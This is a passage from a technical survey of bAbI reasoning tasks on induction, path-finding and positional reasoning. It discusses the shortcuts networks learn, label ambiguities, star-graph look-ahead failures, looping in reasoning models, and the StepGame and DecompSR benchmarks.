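Franke and colleagues changed the data instead of the network, rewriting the task 16 stories so that each contained different colors and different animals, presumably apart from the pair of animals that the question needs. No color is more common than the others in these stories, so the shortcut has a one-in-four chance of being right. They first trained their bidirectional DNC on the rewritten stories and the other nineteen tasks, then continued training on the original data.

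The average error on induction fell from 52.6% ± 1.6 to 0.0% ± 0.0, over five runs each. The network's design and size had not changed, so it had already been capable of the reasoning, but ordinary training had not taught it to do so. Later training on the original stories made the shortcut available again, but the network did not return to it, because the shortcut offers no improvement once a network answers every question correctly.

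Franke and colleagues also report that the other nineteen tasks improved without induction, with mean error falling from about 0.6% to 0.4%. Most of that came from positional reasoning, where error fell from 4.8% ± 4.8 to 1.5% ± 1.8. With five runs and spreads that wide, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The rewritten stories are extra training data, so papers should disclose their use when reporting scores that rely on them. They also help diagnose failures. If a network fails the original task but learns the rewritten one, the shortcut is the problem. If it fails both, the cause is more likely to be too few hops or some other missing mechanism.

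### When members of a species differ in color

Even a perfect reasoner can lose points on task 16, because two animals of the same species may have different colors. Lee and colleagues give an example with four lions. Bernhard and Lily are green, Julius is yellow, and the question asks for Brian's color. The marked answer is green, but they note that yellow would also be defensible, since Julius's color is the most recent evidence about lions.

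The order of the sentences allows several conventions for choosing a lion:

| Convention | Lion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lion whose color comes last in the story | Julius | yellow |
| The colored lion whose species comes last | Lily | green |
| The colored lion whose species comes first | Bernhard | green |
| The most common color among the lions | Bernhard or Lily | green |

The marked supporting facts are that Brian is a lion, Lily is a lion and Lily is green. They rule out the first convention and fit the second best, but one story isn't enough to establish a rule. The released generator code is a rewrite, so it can't show which convention the 2015 files follow. A tester can instead use the supporting facts marked in those files to find which animal supplied the answer in each ambiguous story, and check whether one convention covers them all.

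The convention matters more than the small number of disputed questions suggests. Lee and colleagues' solver missed only about five test questions in 1,000, but the single rule that Mitra and Baral's system learned scored 93.6%, below the pass mark. *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples* (2018) used a different method for learning logical rules but allowed the same forms of rule, and it also learned a single rule that scored 93.6%. The identical scores suggest that the limit comes from the permitted rules, not from how a system searches them.

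Networks that train on thousands of stories can learn the convention. The strongly supervised memory network scored 100%, as did the bidirectional DNC after training on rewritten stories. Both beat the hand-written solver, probably because they learned which animal the benchmark's answers follow when the evidence conflicts. So the last few points on task 16 measure familiarity with the dataset more than skill at induction.

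### Language models and rules they have to find

A language model that sees only a few examples in its prompt has little chance to learn either the shortcut or the convention. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 scored above 90% on induction, where color counting could reach only 57.5%. It scored 57.0% on deduction, which written-out reasoning raised to 95.0%. Most networks of the 2010s, by contrast, learned deduction before induction.

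Separate reading and reasoning steps make the source of an answer easier to trace. *Selection-Inference* (2022) describes a method in which a language model picks out facts and then infers a new statement from them. On task 16, the method can answer in one step or two. In the two-step version, the model first infers a rule about the species from some of the facts and then applies it to the animal in the question. A tester can then see which facts led to the rule, including which animal the model relied on when the evidence conflicts.

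Yang and colleagues solved the task with a logic program that, unlike their programs for counting and path-finding, needs no knowledge of events or directions. Borroto and colleagues also list task 16 as solved, using a system that learns its rules from 1,000 examples instead of having people write them.

In task 16, the relevant feature is always species, the property to predict is always color, and one matching animal is enough. A network learns this pattern once, during training, and then only has to look up the matching animals in each new story. So none of these results shows that a system can discover a rule it wasn't given. Weston and colleagues wrote that a full analysis of induction was beyond the scope of their work and that future tasks should go deeper.

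Finding a hidden rule is harder because the solver has to work out which features matter, and many rules may fit the same examples. Suppose animals differ in three yes-or-no features, such as being large, striped or nocturnal, and a hidden rule determines which are white. There are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of animal and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. With five features there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, more than four billion. Each new kind of animal the solver observes rules out half of the remaining rules, so with five features it would have to see all 32 kinds to be certain, unless it assumes that simple rules are more likely.

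A test of this skill therefore has to change the rule from story to story, include examples that contradict plausible wrong rules, and ask about kinds of animal missing from the examples. It should also accept more than one correct answer or ensure that the examples support only one, because ambiguous evidence would be a much bigger problem in such a test than it is in task 16.

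## Path-finding

Task 19 gives the compass directions between neighboring rooms and asks for the route from one room to another. Lee and colleagues print a complete story:

1. The bedroom is south of the hallway.
2. The bathroom is east of the office.
3. The kitchen is west of the garden.
4. The garden is south of the office.
5. The office is south of the bedroom.

The question is how to go from the garden to the bedroom. Sentences 3 and 4 mention the garden, whose neighbors are the kitchen and the office. Sentences 1 and 5 mention the bedroom, whose neighbors are the hallway and the office. The office neighbors both, so the route runs from the garden through the office to the bedroom.

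The network must still turn the two sentences along this route into moves. According to sentence 4, the garden is south of the office, but the route goes from the garden to the office, so the move is north. Sentence 5 needs the same reversal, so the answer is "north, north", although the word "north" appears nowhere in the story.

A network must do four things to find a path, and it can fail at any of them. It must look ahead to choose north to the office over west to the kitchen, because the right first move depends on what lies beyond it. It must chain two sentences through the room they share. It must invert "south of" into a step north when the route runs in the opposite direction to the sentence. It must also output two moves in the right order and in the form the benchmark expects.

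Task 4 helps to separate these skills because it uses the same kind of sentence, but each question depends on only one sentence. It includes inversion, as in a story that puts the kitchen west of the garden and a question that asks what the garden is east of. The best memory network of 2015 scored 100% on task 4 and 36% on path-finding. The DNC's average errors on the two tasks were 0.4% and 64.6%. Networks can therefore answer questions about single sentences correctly and still fail to find a route, although the answers in task 4 are rooms, not directions.

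### Directions as matrices

Lee and colleagues' hand-written solver shows what a complete solution involves. It represents each room as a vector and each direction as an invertible matrix, with the constraints

$$N = S^{-1}, \qquad E = W^{-1}$$

The sentence "The bedroom is south of the hallway" becomes $b = Sh$. The solver gives the hallway a random vector and then computes the other rooms' vectors one at a time. It sets a sentence aside until one of the two rooms mentioned has a vector, so it doesn't process the story in order.

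| Step | Sentence | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bedroom is south of the hallway. | $b = Sh$ |
| 2 | The office is south of the bedroom. | $o = Sb$ |
| 3 | The bathroom is east of the office. | $\beta = Eo$ |
| 4 | The garden is south of the office. | $g = So$ |
| 5 | The kitchen is west of the garden. | $k = Wg$ |

If only the room on the left of an equation has a vector, the solver instead multiplies that vector by the inverse matrix to find the room on the right, so using a sentence backwards is no harder than using it forwards.

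To answer the question, the solver looks for the pair of moves $X$ that satisfies $b = Xg$. The equations give $g = So = SSb$, and therefore

$$b = S^{-1}S^{-1}g = NNg$$

The solver can find this by trying all sixteen pairs of directions and keeping the one that fits best.

The matrices apply from right to left, so a route north and then west corresponds to $X = WN$. On a real map, going west and then north would end in the same place, but the benchmark accepts only the route through the rooms in the story. A solver that recorded only each room's position could not choose between the two answers. Matrices that satisfy only the constraints above generally give different results for $WN$ and $NW$, which preserves the order of the moves.

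Once the solver has placed every room, it answers any question by comparing two vectors, without searching from room to room. Lee and colleagues suspected that networks struggle with path-finding because the task combines several relations. This explanation applies equally to positional reasoning, and the next section examines it.

### A missing search procedure

Weston and colleagues attributed the failure on path-finding to the lack of a general search procedure, because their best memory network didn't pass the task even with 10,000 training questions.

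This is plausible because of how a memory network chooses sentences. Four sentences in the garden story mention the garden or the bedroom. The network must choose one at the first hop, but nothing in the question or in any single sentence shows that sentence 4 is useful and sentence 3 is not. If it chooses sentence 3, the route leads to the kitchen, which is a dead end. Marking the supporting facts doesn't remove this difficulty, because the marks identify the right sentence only during training.

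The garden story allows ten questions about rooms that are two moves apart. A network that chose the first move at random from the starting room's neighbors but did everything else correctly would get 67% of them right on average. The strongly supervised network scored 68.1% with 10,000 training questions. Failing to look ahead when choosing the first move could explain a score of that size, though one map is too little to show that it does. It could not by itself explain the 36% that the same network scored with 1,000 questions.

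The language-processing pipeline that Weston and colleagues tested for comparison searches more widely, because its structured classifier scores combinations of up to three sentences. Sentences 4 and 5 both mention the office, and between them they mention the garden and the bedroom, so the pair can score well even though neither sentence stands out alone. To limit the number of combinations, the classifier considers only sentences that share a word with the question or with another chosen sentence.

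| System, 1,000 training questions | Path-finding (%) |
|---|---|
| Memory network, variable hops and several answer words | 9 |
| The same, with short word sequences | 3 |
| The same, with the more flexible matching function | 15 |
| The same, with both | 36 |
| Structured classifier with a wider search | 49 |

The classifier's 13-point lead is weak evidence for the search explanation, because the pipeline's outside training data and hand-built features may also have helped it read the sentences. On task 3, which has three supporting facts, the classifier scored 17% while the best memory network scored 100%. Weston and colleagues suspect that ranking so many combinations introduced more mistakes. On path-finding, the memory network improved from 9% to 36% through better reading and matching of sentences, with no change to its search.

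Later networks solved the task without explicit search. With 10,000 training questions, the Neural Reasoner reached 98.4% accuracy and the separately trained entity network 97.7%. A non-linear step between hops also lowers the error, as a later section describes. Two-move routes on a small map need little searching because five sentences make only ten pairs, which a network can weigh in parallel.

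Lee and colleagues suggest that the Neural Reasoner succeeded because several reasoning layers can produce new versions of a statement, such as turning "x is north of y" into "y is south of x". The version that Peng and colleagues tested keeps the sentence vectors fixed and updates only the question, which Lee and colleagues think may be enough for such a simple task. Neither group tested this explanation directly. The bAbI generator can produce three-move questions, which would better test whether a network searches.

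### Reading the story in both directions

Franke and colleagues got the DNC to solve path-finding without giving it a search procedure. They added a second controller that reads the text backwards, and the memory receives signals from both controllers at every word. They made each controller smaller so that both versions had about 891,000 parameters. Over five joint runs of each version, the average path-finding error fell from 43.3% ± 36.7 to 0.0% ± 0.0.

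Franke and colleagues point out that the second controller gives the network information about the question while it reads the story. The question comes last in the bAbI files, so a network that reads only forwards has to store the garden story in a form that will serve any of the ten possible questions. The backward controller starts with the question, so when the network stores the sentence about the garden and the office, it already has the garden as the start of the route. It can store a step north to the office and use less memory for the bathroom. The backward controller has also read the later sentences, so the network can connect a sentence with one that comes after it.

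Another of their experiments supports the idea that the question matters more than the second direction. They tested both versions on questions about CNN news articles, this time with the question placed before the article. The forward-only network answered 69.0% of the test questions correctly and the bidirectional one 69.8%. On the validation questions, the forward-only network was slightly ahead. This evidence is only suggestive because news articles are very different from bAbI stories. A direct test would put the question first in task 19 and retrain the forward-only network.

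Having the question early isn't sufficient. An end-to-end memory network compares the question with every sentence from the first hop onwards, and it still had an error of 66.5% with 10,000 questions. The forward-only DNC was able to find paths, since its best run had an error of 0.8%. Adding a backward controller made training succeed reliably. This counts against the claim that the networks of 2015 failed because they lacked a search algorithm, at least for routes of two moves.

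### The first move of a longer path

Longer paths make look-ahead much harder. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan tested transformers on star graphs, in which several separate arms of equal length run from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, with new random names for the nodes each time. It then gives the center and the tip of one arm, and the network has to write out the path between them. The network doesn't have to invert compass directions, and its only real choice is the first move, because every node after it has a single successor.

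A person can solve this by starting at the tip, finding the link that ends there, and working back to the center. But transformers trained in the usual way, to predict each token from the correct text before it, chose an arm at random. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the failure with twelve-layer transformers on graphs with 2, 10 and 20 arms, and explains how it arises.

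During training, the network is given the correct path up to the node it has to predict. For every node except the first, it can find the current node in the list of links and copy its successor. It learns this rule early, without using the goal. The later nodes then produce almost no error, so they no longer train it to work back from the goal. Only the first node still requires working through the whole chain, and learning part of the chain does not improve that prediction, so the network cannot reach the solution gradually.

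A lack of capacity does not explain the failure, because transformers learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the training so that copying the successor no longer worked. They learned the nodes in reverse order, from the end of the path back to the first move.

A transformer's depth also allows far more look-ahead than these graphs need. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for $k \geq 3$ a transformer with $k$ layers can look ahead

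$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. Once a layer has collected the neighbors of each node, every further layer can double the radius, because a node can combine its own list with the lists of the nodes on it. Three layers are enough for two steps, six layers for nine, and twelve layers for 513. The paths in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' failing experiments had only five nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's formula describes what suitable weights can do, however, and ordinary training may not find them.

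Transformers find paths much better when the graph is stored in their weights instead of given in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues built one fixed star graph with thousands of arms. They trained a transformer on every link separately and on the complete paths of 75% of the arms, then gave it the tips of the remaining arms. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it predicted as many as 100% of these unseen paths. Guessing the arm would succeed at most once in 5,000 tries. The transformer succeeded even when the path training covered only the first move. Mamba, a different kind of sequence network, also succeeded.

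The vectors that the network learns for the nodes explain this result. The vectors for the tip of an arm and for its first node end up closer together than those of nodes on different arms, even on unseen arms, where no training example links the two directly. The network can therefore choose the first move by finding the neighbor of the center whose vector best matches the goal. A network with frozen random vectors failed to learn the task. Training on single links alone produced the same arrangement, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why it arises.

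This resembles Lee and colleagues' solver, which places every room before it answers a question. But each bAbI story describes a new map, so a network has to build the arrangement as it reads and can't rely on a map stored in its weights. In the same experiments, the network trained on large graphs needed to see every link in both directions, because language models that have learned to go from A to B often can't invert the link and go from B to A. This may not be necessary on smaller graphs.

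### Writing the search out

A language model that can write down its attempts doesn't have to choose the right arm at once. It can use depth-first search, a standard method that follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end. At a dead end, the search returns to the last node with an unexplored branch and tries that branch, keeping track of the nodes it has visited. On a star graph with ten arms, it enters five or six arms on average before it finds the goal.

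Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer needs two layers to search a graph efficiently. They measure size as the number of attention heads times the width of the vectors times the numerical precision. On a densely connected graph with $N$ nodes, a single layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as $N^2$ just to find the node that a given node leads to. Two layers can do the complete search with a size on the order of $N \log N$.

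The difference arises because the prompt gives each link as two tokens, the source and then the target. In a single layer, the vector for the target does not include its source, so the layer would have to pass on information about every link. With two layers, the first copies each source into the vector of its target, and the second can then select vectors whose source is the current node and exclude nodes already visited. A memory network avoids this problem because it stores a whole sentence, with both rooms, as one vector.

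Ma and Sojoudi also proved that two-layer transformers can learn the search from written-out training examples that include dead ends and backtracking, and can apply it to graphs they have not seen. Writing out the search probably removes the obstacle in the star-graph experiments, because each step depends on the current node and the visited ones, and the network never has to trace the whole path in one step.

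Without such examples, a model has to discover the search by trial and error, and it may never start learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to find paths in star graphs given in the prompt. The model could write out its reasoning and received a reward only for the correct path. On graphs with ten arms and paths of ten nodes, it never produced a correct path, so it never received a reward to learn from.

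Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on these graphs, including three designed to extract more information from few successes or to encourage varied answers. Accuracy stayed at zero with all four. One method rewards each step that raises a second model's chance of finishing correctly. Even when the second model solved about 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. All four methods worked on graphs with three arms and paths of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

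Adding easier graphs solved the problem, but only if they required the same skill.

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | Behavior the model learned | Hard graphs solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | Exploring branches and going back | yes |
| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | Trying two branches, then answering | no |
| 5 arms, paths of 2 nodes | Looking up a single link | no |
| All three kinds | Exploring branches and going back | yes |

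In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the average reward stopped rising at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. Training on an easy version of a path-finding task can therefore teach a model a shortcut that fails on the hard version. This is a risk when training on two-move bAbI questions and testing on longer ones.

A hard first move can also make a model loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning and sometimes repeat the same text indefinitely. They trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on walks through star graphs that had an extra starting node before the center. At each step, a walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

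If the network can't identify the correct arm among $n$ arms, it splits the 0.7 evenly among them, while the jump back still gets 0.3. With five arms, each gets 0.14, so a network that always takes the most probable step will return to the start every time it reaches the center. By this calculation, loops appear as soon as there are three arms, since $0.7/3$ is less than 0.3. On graphs with five arms of four links, the trained network found the goal in 5.48% of cases when it always took the most probable step, compared with 20% for guessing.

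When the arms had only two links, the same length as the routes in task 19, accuracy was nearly perfect and the loops disappeared. Ordinary training can evidently teach a network to look two moves ahead, which fits the success of later networks on task 19, but difficulty begins with longer routes.

Randomness in choosing the next step helps a network escape a loop but doesn't teach it the right move. Pipis and colleagues also trained a network on walks that sometimes tried a wrong arm. When this network sampled its steps from its learned probabilities, it reached the goal in 72.25% of cases, but its walks were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's.

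Loops can also occur when no move is hard. In another version, the training walks chose arms at random and returned to the start from each wrong tip, so the network had no correct arm to predict. It still slightly favored certain arms, and this bias persisted from one visit to the next. When it always took the most probable step, it went down the same arm about twelve times on average and found the goal in 44% of cases. With random sampling, it found the goal in about 99% of cases, and its walks were of normal length. Training on walks that favored unvisited arms eliminated the loops.

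Real reasoning models show a pattern that either cause could produce. On problems from a high-school mathematics competition, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, while the larger model that supplied its training examples looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of its attempts at the harder problems and 13% at the easier ones. Pipis and colleagues consider these results consistent with the hard-move explanation but don't claim to have shown it outside the star graphs.

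### What the wrong answers reveal

A wrong answer to a path-finding question often shows which step failed. The table shows what each failure would look like for the route from the garden to the bedroom, where the correct answer is "north, north".

| Failure | Typical wrong answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | south, south | The network copies the directions as stated |
| Look-ahead | west, then any move | It goes to the kitchen, which is a real neighbor but a dead end |
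| Chaining | north, south | It combines sentences 4 and 1, which share no room |
| Output format | north | It gives one move, or the right moves in a form the scorer rejects |

The same answer can have several causes, so a tester should look for patterns over many questions. For inversion, the tester can group questions by how many of their two supporting sentences describe a step in the opposite direction to the route. If the generator chooses the wording of each sentence at random, about a quarter of the questions need no inversion, half need one and a quarter need two. A network that does everything except invert would answer only the first quarter correctly and score about 25%. That is within the range of scores networks got in 2015, so this failure would show up in the scores for each group but not in the overall score.

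Grouping questions by how many neighbors the starting room has can test whether a network looks ahead. With one neighbor, the first move involves no choice, so a network without look-ahead should do well. It should get about half the questions right with two neighbors and a third with three. Stories should have the same number of sentences across groups, because longer stories may be harder for other reasons. A simple way to match their lengths is to add sentences about rooms that have no connection to the route.

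A tester can check for chaining as in the first counting experiment, by removing every sentence except the two supporting ones. This leaves no wrong branch to follow, so a network that fails only at look-ahead should improve. If accuracy stays low even though the network can answer one-move questions, such as how to go from the garden to the office, it probably can't combine the two sentences. The tester should first rule out a failure at inversion, which would also keep accuracy low.

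Output problems are often the easiest to spot. A score of exactly 0%, like that of the original memory network, is worse than guessing and usually means that the network can't produce an answer in the required form. Scoring the two moves separately and reading a sample of the raw answers both help to detect this. A language model may write "north, north" when the answer file contains "n,n", or name the rooms instead of the directions.

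If a model writes its answer one move at a time, the tester can also supply the correct first move and ask for the rest. On star graphs, a failure of look-ahead leaves the first move at chance while the later moves are almost perfect. If the model loops, running it again with random sampling helps to separate the two possible causes. If the loops came from slight preferences between equally good moves, accuracy and path length should return to normal. If the model still takes far more steps than it needs, it probably hasn't learned which move is right.

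## Positional reasoning

Lee and colleagues print a complete story from task 17, which asks yes-or-no questions about where colored shapes lie. It has only two sentences. The first puts a triangle above a pink rectangle, and the second puts a blue square to the left of that triangle.

The question is whether the pink rectangle is to the right of the blue square, and the marked answer is yes. Neither sentence mentions both shapes, so a solver has to connect them through the triangle. The triangle and the rectangle are in the same column, and the blue square is to the left of that column, so the rectangle is to the right of the square.

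The marked answer follows only if "above" in a story sentence means directly above. In everyday English, a triangle above a rectangle can also be well off to one side, so the rectangle could lie to the left of the blue square. In the question, however, "to the right of" has to include shapes that are also higher or lower, because the rectangle is below the blue square as well as to its right. A network has to learn both uses from examples.

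### Two steps down are still down

Positional reasoning and path-finding both involve combining directions, but they combine them differently. In path-finding, the answer for a route with two moves south must list both, as "south, south". In task 17, if a red sphere is below a yellow square and a blue square is below the red sphere, the answer is only that the blue square is below the yellow square. Horizontal and vertical position are also independent, so knowing that one shape is to the left of another does not determine whether it is higher or lower, apart from the convention for story sentences.

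The invertible direction matrices that Lee and colleagues use for path-finding therefore don't suit task 17, because applying one twice gives a different result from applying it once. For positions they use matrices $A$, $B$, $L$ and $R$ (above, below, left and right) that are idempotent, which means that repeating them changes nothing:

$$A^2 = A, \qquad A \neq I$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every vector unchanged. Any other idempotent matrix $A$ has no inverse, since multiplying both sides of $A^2 = A$ by $A^{-1}$ would give $A = I$. The solver therefore can't represent "below" with the inverse of the matrix for "above" and needs a separate matrix for each direction.

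Each shape has a vector with four blocks, one per direction. A sentence changes one block and copies the other three. In the story above, the solver starts with a random vector for the pink rectangle and works out the others:

| Shape | Above block | Below block | Left block | Right block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink rectangle | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
| Triangle, above the rectangle | $Ap_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
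| Blue square, left of the triangle | $Ap_1$ | $p_2$ | $Lp_3$ | $p_4$ |

To test whether the rectangle is to the right of the blue square, the solver checks whether the rectangle's right block equals $R$ times the square's right block. This check fails because both right blocks are $p_4$, and $p_4 = Rp_4$ is false for a random vector. The solver must also check the converse relation, that the blue square is to the left of the rectangle. This check succeeds because the square's left block is $L$ times the rectangle's. Either check is enough for a yes, but the solver has to run both because "the square is left of the triangle" changes only the left block, although "the triangle is right of the square" means the same thing.

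If one shape is below another and a third is below that one, the lower two shapes get identical vectors, because $B$ is idempotent and so $BBs_2 = Bs_2$. The vectors therefore don't show which of the two is lower, and the solver would have to get that from the sentence that relates them. This evidently did no harm on the test set, where Lee and colleagues' solver answered every positional question correctly.

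### Several relations or a missing search?

Lee and colleagues suggest that memory networks fail on tasks 17 and 19 because these tasks involve several relations at once. Most other bAbI tasks reduce to chains of a single relation, "belongs to", such as the chain that links the football to Mary and Mary to the garden. Task 4 uses compass directions, but its stories never mix north-south with east-west. In tasks 17 and 19, the vertical and horizontal relations each form their own chain, and a solver has to track the two separately.

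If the rival explanation were right and networks failed because they lack a search procedure, task 17 should be easy, because a two-sentence story has only one pair of sentences to combine and no wrong branch to follow. When a question needs both sentences, marking the supporting facts can't help much beyond giving their order.

The table shows how far networks were from solving the task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report the first six scores. The last two are averages over five runs, which Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) report in *StepGame* alongside their own network, TP-MANN. Guessing gives an error of about 50%.

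| Network | Training questions | Error on task 17 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network, strong supervision | 1,000 | 35.0 |
| Memory network, strong supervision | 10,000 | 24.6 |
| LSTM | 10,000 | 50.1 |
| End-to-end memory network | 1,000 | 51.0 |
| End-to-end memory network | 10,000 | 40.7 |
| End-to-end memory network, larger, non-linear step after each hop | 10,000 | 18.6 |
| Universal Transformer | 10,000 | 1.4 ± 3.4 |
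| TP-MANN | 10,000 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

Additional hops did not substantially reduce the end-to-end network's positional error, which was 40.0% with one hop, 39.7% with two and 41.7% with three after joint training on 10,000 questions per task. Its path-finding error fell from 91.0% with one hop to 73.3% with three. The yes-or-no format does not explain the positional errors either, since the separately trained network had no errors on task 6, which also has yes-or-no questions.

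These results are strong evidence against a missing search as the cause of failure on task 17. The several-relations explanation fits them better but is incomplete. In the second story printed by Lee and colleagues, a red sphere is below a yellow square and above a blue square, and the question is whether the blue square is below the yellow one. Only the vertical direction matters. If the generator picks directions at random, about half the stories should involve only one direction, and a network that failed only on stories that mix directions would score at least 75%. The strongly supervised network scored 75.4% with 10,000 questions, which may be a coincidence. The end-to-end network's 59.3% is too low for this explanation alone to account for.

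Part of the difficulty probably comes earlier, in combining two stated directions into a third. To solve the red-sphere story, a network has to reverse "the sphere is above the blue square" into "the blue square is below the sphere" before it can join the two sentences. The end-to-end network could reverse single sentences, as its error on task 4 was zero. The non-linear step, which a later section examines, and the Neural Reasoner's gains from more data both suggest that networks can learn to combine directions under the right conditions.

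### StepGame

By 2022 several networks had nearly solved task 17, which Shi and colleagues attributed more to weaknesses in the data than to skill at spatial inference. The stories use only four directions and a few fixed phrases, and no question needs more than two sentences. Shi and colleagues also found that 23.2% of the test items appear in the training set. A network that memorized those and guessed the rest would score 61.6%, close to the end-to-end network's score with 10,000 questions but far below the 97% or more of later networks. Leakage therefore can't explain the later scores, although it may have raised the earlier ones. For path-finding, Shi and colleagues compared only the supporting sentences and the question, and found that 80.2% of the test pairs also occur in training.

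Their replacement, StepGame, has eight directions, including the four diagonals. To make a story, the program generates a chain of entities named by letters, picks a random direction for each link, writes one sentence per link and shuffles the sentences. The wording comes from online workers who described pictures of two entities in as many ways as they could, such as "J is at O's 6 o'clock". Each question asks about two random entities from the chain, and the answer is one of the eight directions or "overlap". Two entities overlap if, for example, each is one step to the left of a third. With nine possible answers, random guessing is right about 11% of the time.

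Chains have between one and ten relations. Shi and colleagues trained networks on chains of one to five relations, without irrelevant sentences. They then tested the networks on all ten lengths, with distractor sentences about side branches, separate chains and alternative routes.

TP-MANN, the network they designed for the task, stores relations in much the same way as Lee and colleagues' solver. From each sentence it produces vectors $e$ and $e'$ for the two entities and $r$ for the relation, and it adds their outer product, an array of all products of their entries, to a shared memory. In simplified form, the memory starts as

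$$M = \sum_i e_i \otimes r_i \otimes e'_i$$

Multiplying $M$ by an entity and a relation retrieves the entity stored with them. The network then updates the memory several times, using the same parameters each time. In each update it retrieves an entity for every sentence, uses it to write new links, and subtracts old ones, so it can connect the ends of two sentences that share an entity. Shi and colleagues found that longer chains benefited most from additional updates, though the network needed fewer updates than there were links in the chain. They suggest that some of the inference happens in parallel.

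The table compares accuracy on task 17 and StepGame, including a relation network, which examines entities in pairs.

| Network | Task 17 (%) | 1 relation (%) | 3 relations (%) | 5 relations (%) | 10 relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | 97.3 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.6 | 45.1 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| TP-MANN | 99.9 | 85.8 | 50.2 | 31.3 | 21.5 |

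Accuracy falls as chains get longer, but the relation network had already lost most of its accuracy on chains of one relation, where there is nothing to combine. Unfamiliar sentences and more varied wording could lower the scores of a network that combines directions correctly, so Shi and colleagues go too far in assuming that a network trained without distractors has failed to learn spatial inference if it makes mistakes when they appear.

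### Wrong sentences and overstated lengths

A StepGame item with ten relations seldom needs ten steps. A chain of ten relations has eleven entities and 55 pairs of entities, only one of which is ten steps apart. If every pair is equally likely to be in the question, the average distance is four steps, and 18% of the questions are about neighbors, whose relation is given directly in the text. A system that could answer only those questions and guessed the rest would score about 27%, which is higher than TP-MANN's 21.5%. TP-MANN's score on these items is therefore not evidence that it can reason over long chains.

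The sentences themselves contain errors. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked the 214 sentence templates and found 14 that don't express the intended relation. Most of them state the converse, such as a sentence placing the second entity to the right of the first when the label has the first to the right of the second. Longer stories are more likely to include one of these sentences:

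| Test set | 1 relation (%) | 5 relations (%) | 10 relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 7.6 | 32.5 | 54.3 |
| With distractors | 20.4 | 57.1 | 74.2 |

Some affected items still have correct answers, because the faulty sentence may not lie between the two entities in the question. The errors probably matter more for language models than for networks trained on StepGame. A trained network can learn that an odd phrase always means "right", while a language model reads the phrase as ordinary English and gets the item wrong. Training can't resolve two of the templates, because each stands for more than one relation in the data.

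Li and colleagues released a corrected version and wrote a program that solves it completely. The program matches each sentence to its template, gives each direction an offset on a grid, such as one step right or one step down and left, and adds up the offsets between the two entities. The signs of the horizontal and vertical totals give the answer. Unlike Lee and colleagues' idempotent matrices, this method keeps track of the number of steps until the end, which is necessary because one step left followed by two steps right leaves an entity to the right of where it started.

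Two criticisms also apply to the corrected version of StepGame. According to *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024), its grid gives every item a single solution, which limits its complexity, whereas descriptions of real places often fit several layouts. The number of relations also remains a poor measure of difficulty. McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell (2025) offer a replacement, *DecompSR*, with more than five million items checked by a separate logic solver. Testers can vary the depth of reasoning, the distractors and the wording independently. In the paper's tests, language models coped fairly well with changes in wording but much less well with greater depth.

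### Grids, coordinates and triples

Language models can also fail on StepGame by misreading sentences or by failing to combine them. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, separated these failures by giving models the same stories in different forms. One form lists the relations as triples, such as "A, left, B", which the models extracted themselves. In another, a constraint solver turns the triples into coordinates, and in a third, a program draws the entities on a text grid. The coordinates and grids below include only the entities that the model picked as relevant to the question.

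| Form of the story | LLaMA 3.1-70B, all lengths (%) | Qwen3-32B, all lengths (%) | GPT-5.1, all lengths (%) | GPT-5.1, 1 relation (%) | GPT-5.1, 10 relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44.7 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 99 | 58 |
| Triples | 42.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 100 | 39 |
| Coordinates | 82.3 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 94 | 79 |
| Grid | 86.7 | 84.1 | 88.1 | 92 | 84 |

All three models did worse with triples than with text, even though triples remove the varied wording and require the same reasoning, so reading the sentences was evidently not the main obstacle. Coordinates and grids raised accuracy sharply on long chains, but with them the program has already combined the relations and the model only has to compare two positions. The gains therefore show that the models fail at combining relations, but they don't show that a model reasons better over a grid it has to construct itself. On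 single relations, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with coordinates and grids than with text, as one would expect when some of the extracted relations are wrong.

Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to build the chain of relations between the two entities in the question, place the first at the origin and calculate the coordinates of each of the others in turn. This raised its accuracy on chains of ten relations from 25% to 95%, though they tested only 20 questions per chain length.

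When a model extracts the facts for a separate solver, its errors accumulate over the story. If it translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, it gets every sentence right in about 90% of ten-sentence stories but only 37% of hundred-sentence stories. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) report in *QSTRBench* that accuracy on DecompSR, which includes chains of up to 100 steps, fell as the chains got longer, even when a solver did the reasoning.

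### The strongest models on tables of relations

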